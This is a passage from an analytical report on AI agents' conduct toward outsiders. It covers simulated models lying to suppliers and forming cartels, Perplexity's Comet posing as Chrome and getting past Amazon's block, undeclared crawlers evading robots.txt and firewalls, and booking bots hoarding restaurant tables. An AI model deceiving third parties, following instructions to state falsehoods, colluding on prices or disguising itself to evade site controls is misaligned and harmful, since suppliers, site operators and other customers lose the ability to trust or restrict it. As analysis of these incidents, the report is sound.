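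A customer can also ask for the deception directly. According to Anthropic, a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often followed system prompt instructions to say things it knew were false.

### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic trains Claude to follow a document it calls a constitution, published in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should be honest with everyone it interacts with and avoid even white lies. Its standards for a good professional include refusing to deceive or harm third parties on a client's behalf. Inventing a quote or falsely claiming loyalty to a supplier breaks these rules, even if the owner benefits.

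OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was less direct about suppliers in its 2025 versions. Its main honesty rule was against misleading the user. It also forbade models to take illegal actions, which would cover a real price-fixing agreement, and it aimed to prevent serious harm to people other than the user. None of these provisions clearly covers a small bluff in a negotiation.

Anthropic has a more explicit rule about third parties than OpenAI, but its models broke that rule most visibly. Several Claude models joined or organized cartels, while GPT-5.5 stayed out of them. The comparison covers only a few models in one family of simulations, so it provides little evidence about which company's approach works better. A developer's written rules are evidence of what it wants from a model, but a supplier who relied on them in these runs would have trusted the models too much.

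An owner could put the same rules into the agent's instructions. TechRepublic recommends explicitly banning false claims to counterparties and price coordination with competitors, and requiring human approval for some acts that affect outsiders, such as refusing a refund. It cites a separate test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behavior of every model tested. Such instructions are easy to write, but an owner who profits from the lies has little reason to add them.

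## Shopping agents that Amazon tried to keep out

Unlike the fictional suppliers and shoppers in Andon Labs' simulations, Amazon could go to court over what agents did. When shopping agents began placing orders in its store, Amazon noticed, protested, blocked them and eventually sued one of their developers, the AI company Perplexity. The agents' customers, who were also Amazon's customers, had sent the agents there and had little reason to object.

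### From a warning to a lawsuit

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Kaba says Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had settled terms.

Perplexity then developed a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can find and buy products. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be allowed to use the store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Perplexity declined to give the Assistant its own user-agent string, a label that would have let Amazon recognize the agent and block it. Amazon says that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome, so the agent's visits looked like a person's.

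Amazon spotted Perplexity's agent in early August 2025 and asked the company to identify it. Perplexity refused, so on August 19 Amazon put up a technical barrier around customers' private accounts. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released an update that got past it, according to the complaint quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon raised the matter twice in September with Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas. By Amazon's account, he did not deny that the agent went unidentified. On October 31 Amazon gave Perplexity three days to comply, and on November 4 it sued.

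Customers watching Comet would not have seen the label. The model behind the Assistant did not choose the label or write the August 2025 update, so the case is evidence about the developer's behavior and provides little evidence about whether the model tends to deceive.

### An order that never took effect

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and on a similar California law. The CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and obtains information from it. A company that sues under this part of the law must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

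On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is undecided. She found "strong evidence" that Comet had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity had to stop using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data that the agents had obtained.

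ABC Color's *Un juez prohíbe temporalmente a la IA de Perplexity realizar compras* (2026) reports that the loss Amazon documented was largely its spending on tools to keep Comet out. This is somewhat circular, because a shop that tolerated the agent would not have spent the money.

The order was due to take effect on March 17. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, put it on hold before then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). On August 4, a unanimous panel vacated (canceled) the order. The judges found only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the two anti-hacking laws, and they did not decide the whole case.

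### Who visits the shop

The judges began with what travels between the machines. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out their description, which comes to four steps:

1. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
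3. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction for the next operation on the page.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Amazon's servers exchange data only with the customer's browser. Perplexity's servers see pictures of the store and send directions, but they never contact it.

Under the CFAA, accessing a computer means entering it, and on this description Perplexity's machines did not enter Amazon's. The judges then considered whether Perplexity had entered by using the Assistant as its tool, and decided that it had not, because the customer directs the Assistant and the customer's browser does the communicating. The Assistant could not be the one that entered, because the law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and that word means a person. That left the customer as the one who accessed Amazon's computers. California's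 law defines access more broadly, but it also depends on which person accesses the computer or causes the access, so the claim under that law failed too.

The judges were also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favor of the accused. If Perplexity was violating the CFAA, customers who used the Assistant to shop might be guilty of helping the company do so.

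The ruling seems most open to challenge on Amazon's argument that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant's actions. When a customer asks for toner, Perplexity's servers, not the customer, choose the clicks, and each click determines what the browser requests from Amazon next. The judges accepted that a developer with more control over its agent might count as the visitor, but they did not say how much control that would take.

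Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter and put up blocks. Power's conduct sounds much like Comet's, but Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray add that the 2016 court focused on authorization and largely assumed that Power had accessed the site.

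| Case | How the software reached the site | Outcome under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures, 2016 | The company's own systems sent messages through Facebook | The company was liable |
| BrandTotal, 2022 | A browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to the user's computer | The extension did not access Meta's servers |
| Comet, 2026 | A browser on the customer's computer followed instructions from Perplexity | The customer, not Perplexity, probably accessed the site |

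### After the ruling

The judges limited their decision to the anti-hacking laws and to how the evidence showed the Assistant worked. They left open claims in contract or tort (the law of civil wrongs), and noted in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. They did not settle the dispute over the user-agent string, which no longer mattered once they had decided that Perplexity was not the visitor.

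Contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ Labs, which collected data from LinkedIn profiles. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that collecting public data did not violate the CFAA. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger group of judges. The court refused on September 10, and no judge requested a vote on it, according to Search Engine Journal. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon went back to the lower court with an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable, according to *Perplexity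 Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026).

Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that by December 1 the judge had cut some of the amended complaint but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. These claims are still unproven. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's servers when the customer uses certain devices, the main reason for the August ruling will not hold for those devices.

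### A customer who reports the breach

The ruling may mean that customers who report an agent are also reporting themselves, although this is an inference and the judges did not address it. If the customer is the one who accesses the site, a customer who tells Amazon that an agent hid its identity is describing their own visit.

Amazon's terms of service make this worse by holding customers to a rule they can't easily follow. The terms require agents to include identifying text in their requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. The customer agreed to the terms when opening an account, but ordinarily has no control over what the agent sends. That is up to the developer, who did not agree to the terms for that account.

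Nobody yet knows what consequences a customer could face. In his comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users. According to the legal technology company HaystackID, Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt expects platforms to send users demand letters and sue them, as the record industry once did. A shop has good reasons not to sue its customers, and closing an account would be cheaper, but the fear of losing an account is enough to keep a customer from reporting an agent's misbehavior.

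Even without that fear, the flagging rule implies that customers will stay silent. Suppose 10,000 customers use an agent and the shop spends $5,000 on keeping it out. Each customer then accounts for 50 cents of the harm. If the agent saves a customer $10 worth of time and reporting takes $20 worth of trouble, the customer will report only if they value the shop's money at more than 60 times their own. These numbers are invented, apart from the legal threshold of $5,000, but any harm spread over so many customers looks trivial to each of them, and only the shop sees the total.

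Reporting the breach to the developer would carry less risk, but Perplexity didn't need a report because it already knew how its agent presented itself and Amazon had complained repeatedly.

Customers do act when their own interests are at stake. In late November 2026, some Comet users filed a proposed class action alleging that the browser collected their browsing histories even after they had opted out (Kim, 2026, *Perplexity AI Misled Comet Users On Privacy, Suit Says*).

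Amazon knows whose account is in use because the customer has logged in, but it has trouble telling whether a person or an agent is using the account.

### How Amazon shut out Muse

On September 8, 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can send emails, make bookings and shop. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of September 20, people who had sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Bishop (2026) first reported this in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

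Amazon could not have used robots.txt to block Muse, because rules in that file identify visitors by their user-agent strings and Meta has published none for Muse. Two days after the block, Search Engine Journal counted 99 named agents that Amazon's file bars from the entire site. They include three of the five crawlers in Meta's documentation, but Muse is not one of the five.

Meta had been fairly open about how Muse's traffic would look. In an engineering post on launch day, it told customers that when Muse browses the internet, it "will appear as your activity". The sentence is in a data policy passage about how using Muse can influence the ads a person sees. A customer who read it would have learned that websites cannot easily tell the agent from its owner, but would have had no particular reason to connect this with Amazon's terms.

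Amazon did tell them apart, since it showed Muse's sessions a different page. It has not explained how, and smaller sites may not be able to do the same. A declared label would help those sites only if agents sent it honestly, which is one argument for the signed identities that some engineers propose.

Amazon also objected that Muse "appears to capture and store customer credentials". Meta gives each customer a virtual machine, a software-based computer running on hardware elsewhere, and says it keeps the credentials there. It says the model handles only placeholders, and a separate program substitutes the real password as a request leaves the machine. Amazon published no evidence for its suspicion, and Search Engine Journal found no independent check of Meta's description. The companies agree that Muse stores credentials but disagree about whether that is dangerous.

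It is also unclear whether the August ruling extends to Muse. Comet's browser runs on the customer's own computer, whereas Muse's runs in the cloud on a machine that Meta supplies. Amazon could therefore argue that Meta's systems visit its store directly. Meta could reply that each virtual machine in effect belongs to one customer and follows that customer's instructions. Meta's position is somewhat ironic because Facebook, now part of Meta, won the Power Ventures case.

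For now Amazon has relied on its terms, which bind the customer and not Meta. Everything Amazon objects to in Muse is Meta's doing, but the notice tells customers that they are breaking the rules by shopping through it. Customers also lose out because their orders no longer go through. Some will presumably complain, but they are more likely to demand access than to report that the agent concealed what it was.

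### Limits at other companies

Other companies also restrict agents. Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* reports that eBay's user agreement forbids agents from buying on a person's behalf without eBay's permission. Delta has no arrangement for outside agents to book flights on its website, though it would not confirm that it deliberately blocks any.

Banks have more to lose from an agent that acts in a customer's name. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, said in October that some agents move money by using shared login details and reading the screen. The bank blocks these methods where it can. Barnum warned that customers who share their login details could be responsible if the agent does something they did not want. That warning gives customers a reason to supervise an agent closely, and perhaps not to tell the bank they used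 one.

A block does not prove that the agent did anything wrong. Walmart is one of Muse's retail partners, yet its checks that visitors are human sometimes stopped the agent, which Walmart says it did not intend. Zillow, the property site, admits that its defenses against data collection occasionally block agents that it allows.

### Two accounts of what Amazon is protecting

Amazon says its case is about openness and security. A spokesperson compared shopping agents with food delivery apps, which Amazon says operate openly and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. In its lawsuit, Amazon described Comet's visits as a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Kaba cites published reports that attackers could hijack Comet and steal data through it, and argues that an agent in disguise keeps Amazon from managing such risks.

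Amazon also told the court that the agents distort its advertising business, according to ABC Color. This could happen if an agent posing as a person loads ads that no person sees. An advertiser that pays for those views is an injured third party, and it would not learn of the harm from the customer or from Amazon's notice.

Perplexity thinks Amazon's objection is entirely about advertising. In a filing quoted by Marketing Brew's *What the Perplexity-Amazon lawsuit could mean for digital advertising* (2026), its lawyers wrote that agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads Amazon shows its users. Amazon denied that it was worried about customers missing ads, and said its reputation would suffer when they missed cheaper products, faster delivery and its recommendations. Cooley reports that the appeals judges found this evidence of harm weak and abstract.

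The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group with no retail business to protect, filed a brief supporting Perplexity. The judges said it gave the clearest explanation of the system. EFF argues that the tool belongs to the person who operates it, and that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers who build helpful tools. The judges showed some sympathy for this view, writing that banning the agent "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

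EFF makes a strong argument that customers should choose the tool they shop with, but a weaker one that the tool may conceal that it is an agent. Even when a customer has every right to send an agent to a shop, the shop still has an interest in knowing that it is dealing with one. However, Amazon wants to know partly so that it can refuse agents. That refusal is hard to justify by the load on Amazon's servers, because an agent that buys one kettle adds very little, unlike the bulk page requests that overload publishers' sites.

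### What a rival's complaint is worth

Amazon would have reasons to object to Comet and Muse even if both behaved perfectly. It sells its own shopping agents, including Alexa for Shopping, and it earned more than $68 billion from advertising in 2025, according to Search Engine Journal, citing GeekWire.

The mere fact that Amazon complained should count for little as evidence of misbehavior, because a platform might well complain about a rival's agent even if the agent behaved properly. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a platform would complain 90 percent of the time if a rival's agent misbehaved and 60 percent of the time if it did not. Someone who thought misbehavior was as likely as not should raise that estimate from 50 percent to only 60 percent after a complaint. If a site with nothing to sell would complain 50 percent of the time when an agent misbehaved and 5 percent of the time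 when it did not, its complaint should raise the same estimate to about 91 percent.

Amazon's detailed allegations can count for much more, because some of them don't rest on Amazon's word. Meta itself announced that Muse's browsing would look like the customer's. Perplexity refused an identifying label and, according to Thubron in *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent*, has argued that its agent need not identify itself. The claim that these agents visited Amazon without identifying themselves is therefore solid, whatever Amazon's motives. Amazon's allegation that an update got past the barrier within a day is specific and dated, so Perplexity's release records could confirm or refute it.

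Amazon's security claims are weaker. Its expert could not fully reproduce the risks Amazon alleged, according to HaystackID, and the judges were unconvinced. Published reports about Comet suggest that some of the danger was real, but the people most at risk from a hijacked browser are its users, who have a strong reason to complain themselves.

Competition also affects which agents people find out about. Amazon has the money and the motive to detect a competitor's undeclared agent, and customers have neither. Amazon has no such motive to look for faults in Buy for Me, its own agent that shops on other companies' sites. It says that Buy for Me identifies itself and lets brands opt out, but the brands can judge better than Amazon whether that works. A count of platforms' complaints would therefore mostly reflect which companies compete with each other.

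Looking at how a platform treats agents that identify themselves is one way to tell the two motives apart. Amazon's robots.txt file lists one of Google's shopping agents by name and bars it from the whole store. Amazon has said it expects to work with outside agents over time, and it may have agreements that the file does not show. But as long as identifying an agent mainly gets it blocked, developers have a commercial reason not to identify theirs, and their customers have no reason to ask them to.

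## Automated page requests that overload publishers' websites

Many publishers complain mainly about the load on their servers, whereas Amazon objected to shopping agents that added almost none. AI companies' software requests so many pages that some publishers' sites have slowed down or gone offline, and the publishers pay for the extra capacity.

### Three reasons for requesting a page

An AI company may request a web page to train a model, build a search index, or answer a question a user has just asked. OpenAI runs a separate program for each purpose and tells site operators in its documentation whether each one follows robots.txt.

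| Program | What it does with a page | Who is waiting for it | Does robots.txt apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects it as possible training data | Nobody | Yes |
| OAI-SearchBot | Uses it for ChatGPT's search results | Nobody yet | Yes |
| ChatGPT-User | Opens it to answer a user's question | That user | The rules "may not apply" |

Developers run training and indexing crawlers for their own purposes, so no customer reviews what the crawlers do. When an agent fetches a page for a customer, the customer sees only the answer and can't tell whether the site had forbidden the visit or slowed down because of it.

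Crawlers probably still cause more of the traffic than user-triggered fetchers do. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) reports that these fetchers made up about a fifth of the AI bot traffic seen by the network company Fastly by mid-2025. But their requests grew more than 15-fold during 2025, according to a count the paper cites from Cloudflare, a company that relays and protects traffic for many websites.

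### Complaints about Anthropic's crawler in 2024

In July 2024, two companies complained publicly about ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler. Engadget's *Websites accuse AI startup Anthropic of bypassing their anti-scraping rules and protocol* reports that the crawler allegedly visited the freelance marketplace Freelancer 3.5 million times in four hours, or about 240 times a second. Freelancer's chief executive, Matt Barrie, said the traffic slowed the site for everyone, and the company eventually blocked the crawler entirely. The repair-guide site iFixit counted a million hits in a day, which set off an alarm that woke its staff at 3 a.m.

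Anthropic answered that it respects robots.txt, tries to cause little disruption and was investigating. iFixit's experience supports the first claim, because the crawler stopped once iFixit added a line naming it to robots.txt. Until then, iFixit had relied on its terms of service, which forbade using its content for training. Freelancer accused the crawler of ignoring a robots.txt ban, which is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's answer.

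### The day Trusted Reviews went down

On August 16, 2025, AI programs requested pages from the consumer technology site Trusted Reviews 1.6 million times, compared with 70,000 to 100,000 on an average day. The site went down several times. Chris Dicker, chief executive of its publisher, Candr Media Group, told Press Gazette that the company then learned it would have to pay more for hosting.

In that interview Dicker attributed all 1.6 million requests to OpenAI and said ChatGPT had sent about 300 visitors in return, or one for every 5,300 requests. Tobitt's earlier article, *AI bots bombard publisher websites with ‘no meaningful value exchange’*, gives 1.6 million as the total for all AI programs and says they sent 603 visitors, or one for every 2,650 requests. Both accounts show far fewer visits per request than is typical. TollBit, which helps publishers monitor and charge bots, found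 one visit for every 179 requests on European publishers' sites in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*.

These ratios measure what a publisher gets in return, not the load on its servers. Spread over a day, 1.6 million requests come to fewer than 19 a second, a small fraction of the rate Freelancer reported. The outages therefore probably came from short bursts, or from pages that required a lot of server work. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Sayyid and colleagues in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. At that rate, 40,000 to 160,000 ordinary questions would account for all 1.6 million requests.

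Dicker emailed OpenAI, wrote to its staff on LinkedIn and left messages on their mobile phones, and says he heard nothing. When he approached an employee at an event, the employee told him to get in touch. OpenAI answered him once in public, when Varun Shetty, its head of media partnerships, replied to a LinkedIn post. Shetty said the site's robots.txt file allowed OAI-SearchBot and that blocking that bot should solve the problem. Dicker told Tobitt that the spike came from ChatGPT-User, which the file already banned.

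Some of the requests may have come from impostors, because any program can call itself ChatGPT-User. A site can check requests against the addresses OpenAI publishes for its programs, but neither Press Gazette article mentions anyone doing so. Impostors probably don't explain everything, though, since TollBit's dashboard showed OpenAI ignoring the site's robots.txt file 12.2 million times in three months, and Shetty did not dispute in replying that the traffic was OpenAI's.

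### Whether fetchers obey robots.txt

When Dicker complained, OpenAI still stated in its documentation that all three of its programs followed robots.txt. It dropped ChatGPT-User from that commitment in December 2025, according to PPC Land. Five measurements of ChatGPT-User from before and after the change differ widely.

| Period | Who measured, and where | What ChatGPT-User did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Duke University researchers, on one busy university site | Obeyed a full ban but mostly ignored a partial one |
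| August 2025 | Cloudflare, on new test sites | Read the file and stopped |
| Late 2025 | TollBit, on publishers' sites | Made 42% of its requests to sites that had banned it |
| First half of 2026 | TollBit, on European publishers' sites | Opened banned pages on nearly half of the sites that named it |
| September to November 2026 | Chen and colleagues, on two test sites | Never requested the file |

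In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, the Duke researchers Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed one site's robots.txt file every two weeks, making it stricter each time, and calculated what share of each bot's requests complied. Under a full ban, where only requests for the file itself counted as compliant, ChatGPT-User, GPTBot and ClaudeBot all scored 1.00, while PerplexityBot scored 0.20. When the file left one section of the site open, ChatGPT-User scored only 0.13. Average compliance across bots fell as the rules tightened, from 0.62 when the file specified a 30-second delay between pages to 0.26 under the full ban.

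The score for a full ban is flawed because a bot can raise it by rereading the file. A bot that opens one forbidden page scores 0.90 if it read the file nine times, but only 0.50 if it read the file once. This does not affect the perfect scores, since those bots opened no forbidden pages.

The figure for late 2025 comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, which also reports that 30 percent of all AI bot requests in that quarter bypassed robots.txt. Most of the quarter had passed before OpenAI changed its documentation. Either the program's behavior changed before the wording did, or TollBit's method detects violations that small tests miss. TollBit sells a paywall for bots, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It also counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, regardless of what the developer has promised, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply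 To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. A low count doesn't prove good behavior either, because few sites may ban the bot in question. In TollBit's data, only 9 percent of European sites ban Anthropic's fetcher, Claude-User.

Chen and colleagues could match requests to questions more reliably because they gave each AI service a web address with a different tag and put a secret code on each page that the service could report only if it had read the page. Claude-User had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9 percent of its page requests, while ChatGPT-User never did. The fetcher behind xAI's Grok labeled itself as an ordinary browser, and the researchers could not tie any request for robots.txt to it.

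They conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt, but their own robots.txt file allowed every visitor to access every page, so no fetcher could have violated it. The conclusion is still reasonable for OpenAI, because its program never read the file and could hardly have followed the rules unless it got them from another OpenAI crawler. It is less certain for xAI, because any requests it made for the file would have been hard to recognize.

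The developers' stated policies also differ. Perplexity and Google, like OpenAI, say robots.txt need not bind a fetcher acting for a user, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey it. The standard sets rules for crawlers and doesn't mention user-triggered fetches. Perplexity argues that an assistant opening a page for someone is doing what a browser does. That comparison fits a single visit well, but Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also keep the page and use it to answer other people's questions, which a personal browser does not do. This reuse spares the site some load, because one request can serve many users.

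### What the requests cost the host

Large sites keep copies of popular pages on servers close to their readers. A request for a rarely read page has to go to the main data center instead, which costs more. AI crawlers request many such pages. Chen and colleagues cite figures from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, showing that bots account for about 35 percent of page views but more than 65 percent of the most resource-intensive requests. If the two percentages cover comparable traffic, a bot's page view is at least three times as likely to be resource-intensive as a person's.

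In a laboratory test by Zhang and colleagues, also cited by Chen and colleagues, the number of requests that stored copies could not satisfy doubled once AI traffic reached a quarter of the total.

An overloaded server can send a Retry-After message that specifies how long visitors should wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues set the wait to ten seconds and tested the page fetchers of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None of them waited and then tried again. Anthropic's gave up, which does the site no harm. OpenAI's retried too early after one of the two errors the researchers tested. xAI's sent overlapping requests whether or not a page worked, with a median of six per question, and made between 57 and 77 when the researchers put it in an endless chain of redirects. Grok users get one answer regardless of how many requests xAI's fetcher makes.

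### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

Some site operators who use Cloudflare complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had banned its two declared programs in robots.txt and blocked them with a firewall. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues, August 2025) describes how Cloudflare investigated. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all bots from them, and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers about the sites' contents.

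According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests followed from a program that posed as Google Chrome on a Mac and kept changing its network addresses. They estimated that the disguised program made 3 to 6 million requests a day, on top of 20 to 25 million from the declared one. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added a block available even to sites on its free plan.

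Perplexity's *Agents or Bots?* (2025) replied that Cloudflare had blamed Perplexity for another company's traffic. Perplexity said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, and that it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. That would be at most 1.5 percent of the disputed traffic. Perplexity also accused Cloudflare of hiding its methods and seeking publicity. It said its own assistant visits pages only when a user asks and does not store them or train on them.

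Perplexity's reply casts doubt on the volume of requests but doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe sites that had banned it. Its occasional use of BrowserBase might explain this, which would mean Cloudflare was right that Perplexity evaded the bans but overstated how often. The argument that Perplexity was acting for users may excuse a fetcher from following robots.txt, but the operators had also blocked Perplexity's programs outright, and getting around a block is closer to the behavior that matters for safety.

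Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had a commercial reason to publish. But it ran the same test on ChatGPT and reported that ChatGPT-User stopped when told to, and anyone who buys a domain can repeat the experiment. Perplexity's users had no reason to report the undeclared visits, because the visits gave them better answers. When Cloudflare successfully blocked the visits, the answers became less specific.

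### What site operators can and cannot see

A site's records show how often pages are requested, when, from which network addresses and under what label. The site's operator can often tell from these records which developer's software is requesting pages, but not which customer the software is working for or what that customer asked. The operator also cannot tell how many answers, if any, used a page.

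The requests may not even include the developer's name. xAI's requests came from more than a thousand networks, and in a sample of 100, only 38 came from hosting companies. Blocking the rest by address could also block people who share those networks.

Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement*, recommends that developers cryptographically sign each request with a private key. The site checks the signature against a public key in a registry, so an impostor cannot fake the signature. The signature identifies the developer but not the customer. Srinivasan describes payment systems that could also identify the account behind a request, though she warns that a few identity providers could come to control who may use the web.

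To stop an overload, a publisher usually needs only the developer's name, because the developer decides how many pages its software opens for each question and can slow all of its requests at once. An individual ChatGPT user who learned about the problem at Trusted Reviews could do little except ask fewer questions.

### Blocking, charging and new terms

Operators whose complaints fail can block the requests themselves. On September 15, 2026, Cloudflare changed its default settings for new sites. In *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker), the company sorts AI traffic into Search, Training and Agent. The Agent category includes ChatGPT-User. By default, new sites now block Training and Agent bots on pages that carry ads and allow Search bots. Operators can change these settings. More than 20 percent of web domains use Cloudflare, so the defaults could affect a large part of the web over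 time.

Cloudflare's defaults protect advertising revenue more than servers. A page without ads uses as much server capacity as a page with them, but the defaults leave pages without ads open to every recognized bot. Cloudflare treats pages with ads differently because it takes an ad as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page.

Publishers can also charge bots. TollBit lets publishers set a fee for each bot visit, and Candr planned to use it. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) explains that Cloudflare began with a similar scheme but announced a move to payment by use in July 2026, because a bot may fetch an article once and use it a thousand times.

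Trusted Reviews has also changed its terms and posted a notice that AI companies must pay for access. Dicker could invoice them £500 per article and pursue the debts in a small-claims court. He told Press Gazette that every bot he tracks ignores the notice and that he had not yet decided whether to send invoices. This approach avoids a copyright dispute, but a court might doubt that a program accepts a contract by loading a page.

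### What blocking costs harmless users

Blocking a whole category of bots stops a single request made for one person as well as the mass requests that overload a site. Perplexity gives the example of someone researching a medical condition whose assistant can no longer open the relevant pages. The defenses can also affect people browsing for themselves. Engadget notes that users of shared private networks sometimes have to prove they are human because their traffic resembles a bot's. Sites can also become harder to find, because Google uses one crawler for both search and training, and Cloudflare now blocks it for operators who choose to block Training.

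Publishers that block AI crawlers may also lose readers. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who banned AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and that the drop also appeared in data on human browsing. Lost clicks from AI tools can hardly explain a drop that large, since these tools supply only about 0.12 percent of publishers' referrals, according to TollBit. The publishers that blocked crawlers may have been losing readers for other reasons.

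Bans in robots.txt most hurt the customers of developers that obey them. In TollBit's data, 26 percent of North American sites ban Claude-User, so if Claude-User obeys robots.txt, as Anthropic has promised, Claude's users get answers without those sites' pages. A customer who compares two assistants by their answers may well prefer the one that ignored the ban.

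## Booking agents and scarce restaurant tables

When an agent books a restaurant table, nobody else can have it, whereas a publisher's page is still available after an agent reads it. A resource grab is an act that gets a customer something scarce at the expense of the others who want it and of whoever supplies it. People have always competed for good tables, and there is nothing wrong with getting one. Agents change the competition because they can keep trying with almost no effort or expense for the customer, while the extra attempts burden the restaurant and its booking service.

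The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов* summarizes a Guardian report from late November 2026 that restaurants were struggling with booking agents. In the United States, agents could refresh a page thousands of times and take every free table, so the booking service Resy banned bots. Sources at Resy said it had to block many accounts that used bots to book 4 Charles Prime Rib, a New York steakhouse. In Britain, some restaurant owners were taking more bookings by phone.

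### Which bots did what

The best-documented case involved Instinct, an agent made by the startup Spear Street Technology. In late summer 2026, an investor asked Instinct for a table at 4 Charles Prime Rib. According to ynet's *מתווכחים על ארוחה שאף אחד מהם לא טעם*, the agent sent Resy about 200 requests an hour. When new reservations were due, it checked every 0.4 seconds, a rate of 9,000 an hour. Resy blocked the investor's account, then restored it but told him that it does not allow outside bots. Readers could easily blame another agent, Muse, for the ban, because coverage of the report mentions Muse's millions of American downloads immediately before it.

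The investor had only sent Instinct a text message, and he learned of the block when he next tried to use Resy himself. Instinct does not identify itself to websites, according to *How to Detect Instinct’s AI Agent* by Fingerprint, which sells bot-detection software, so Resy would have had trouble recognizing the agent from a label.

Muse does compete for tables when a customer asks it to. In The Indian Express' *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, a columnist asked Muse and OpenAI's rival agent, dots, to book a table at a 12-seat restaurant in California. Both failed repeatedly before dots reached the confirmation screen. Muse's failure to get one scarce table is far from evidence that it books up every table on Resy.

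Older bots did much of what the recent reports describe. Some people built them for their own use. *San Francisco foodies steal the best restaurant reservations using coding skills* (Kastrenakes) describes an engineer whose script emailed him the moment a table opened at a favorite restaurant. Resellers used bots to book tables under other people's names, then sold the reservations. The Week's *It's not your imagination — restaurant reservations are becoming harder to get* relays an estimate that such bots might check an app 10 or even 100 times a second. A manager at the New York bar Double Chicken Please told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that suspicious bookings came with jumbled email addresses, disconnected phone numbers and invalid credit cards, so the bar could not collect its $20 cancellation fee.

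| | Resale bots | Personal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the table | Whoever buys the reservation | The customer who sent the agent |
| Account details | Often false | Usually the customer's own |
| Fastest reported checking | 10 to 100 times a second | 2.5 times a second (Instinct) |
| If nobody turns up | The fee may be impossible to collect | The restaurant can charge a real card |

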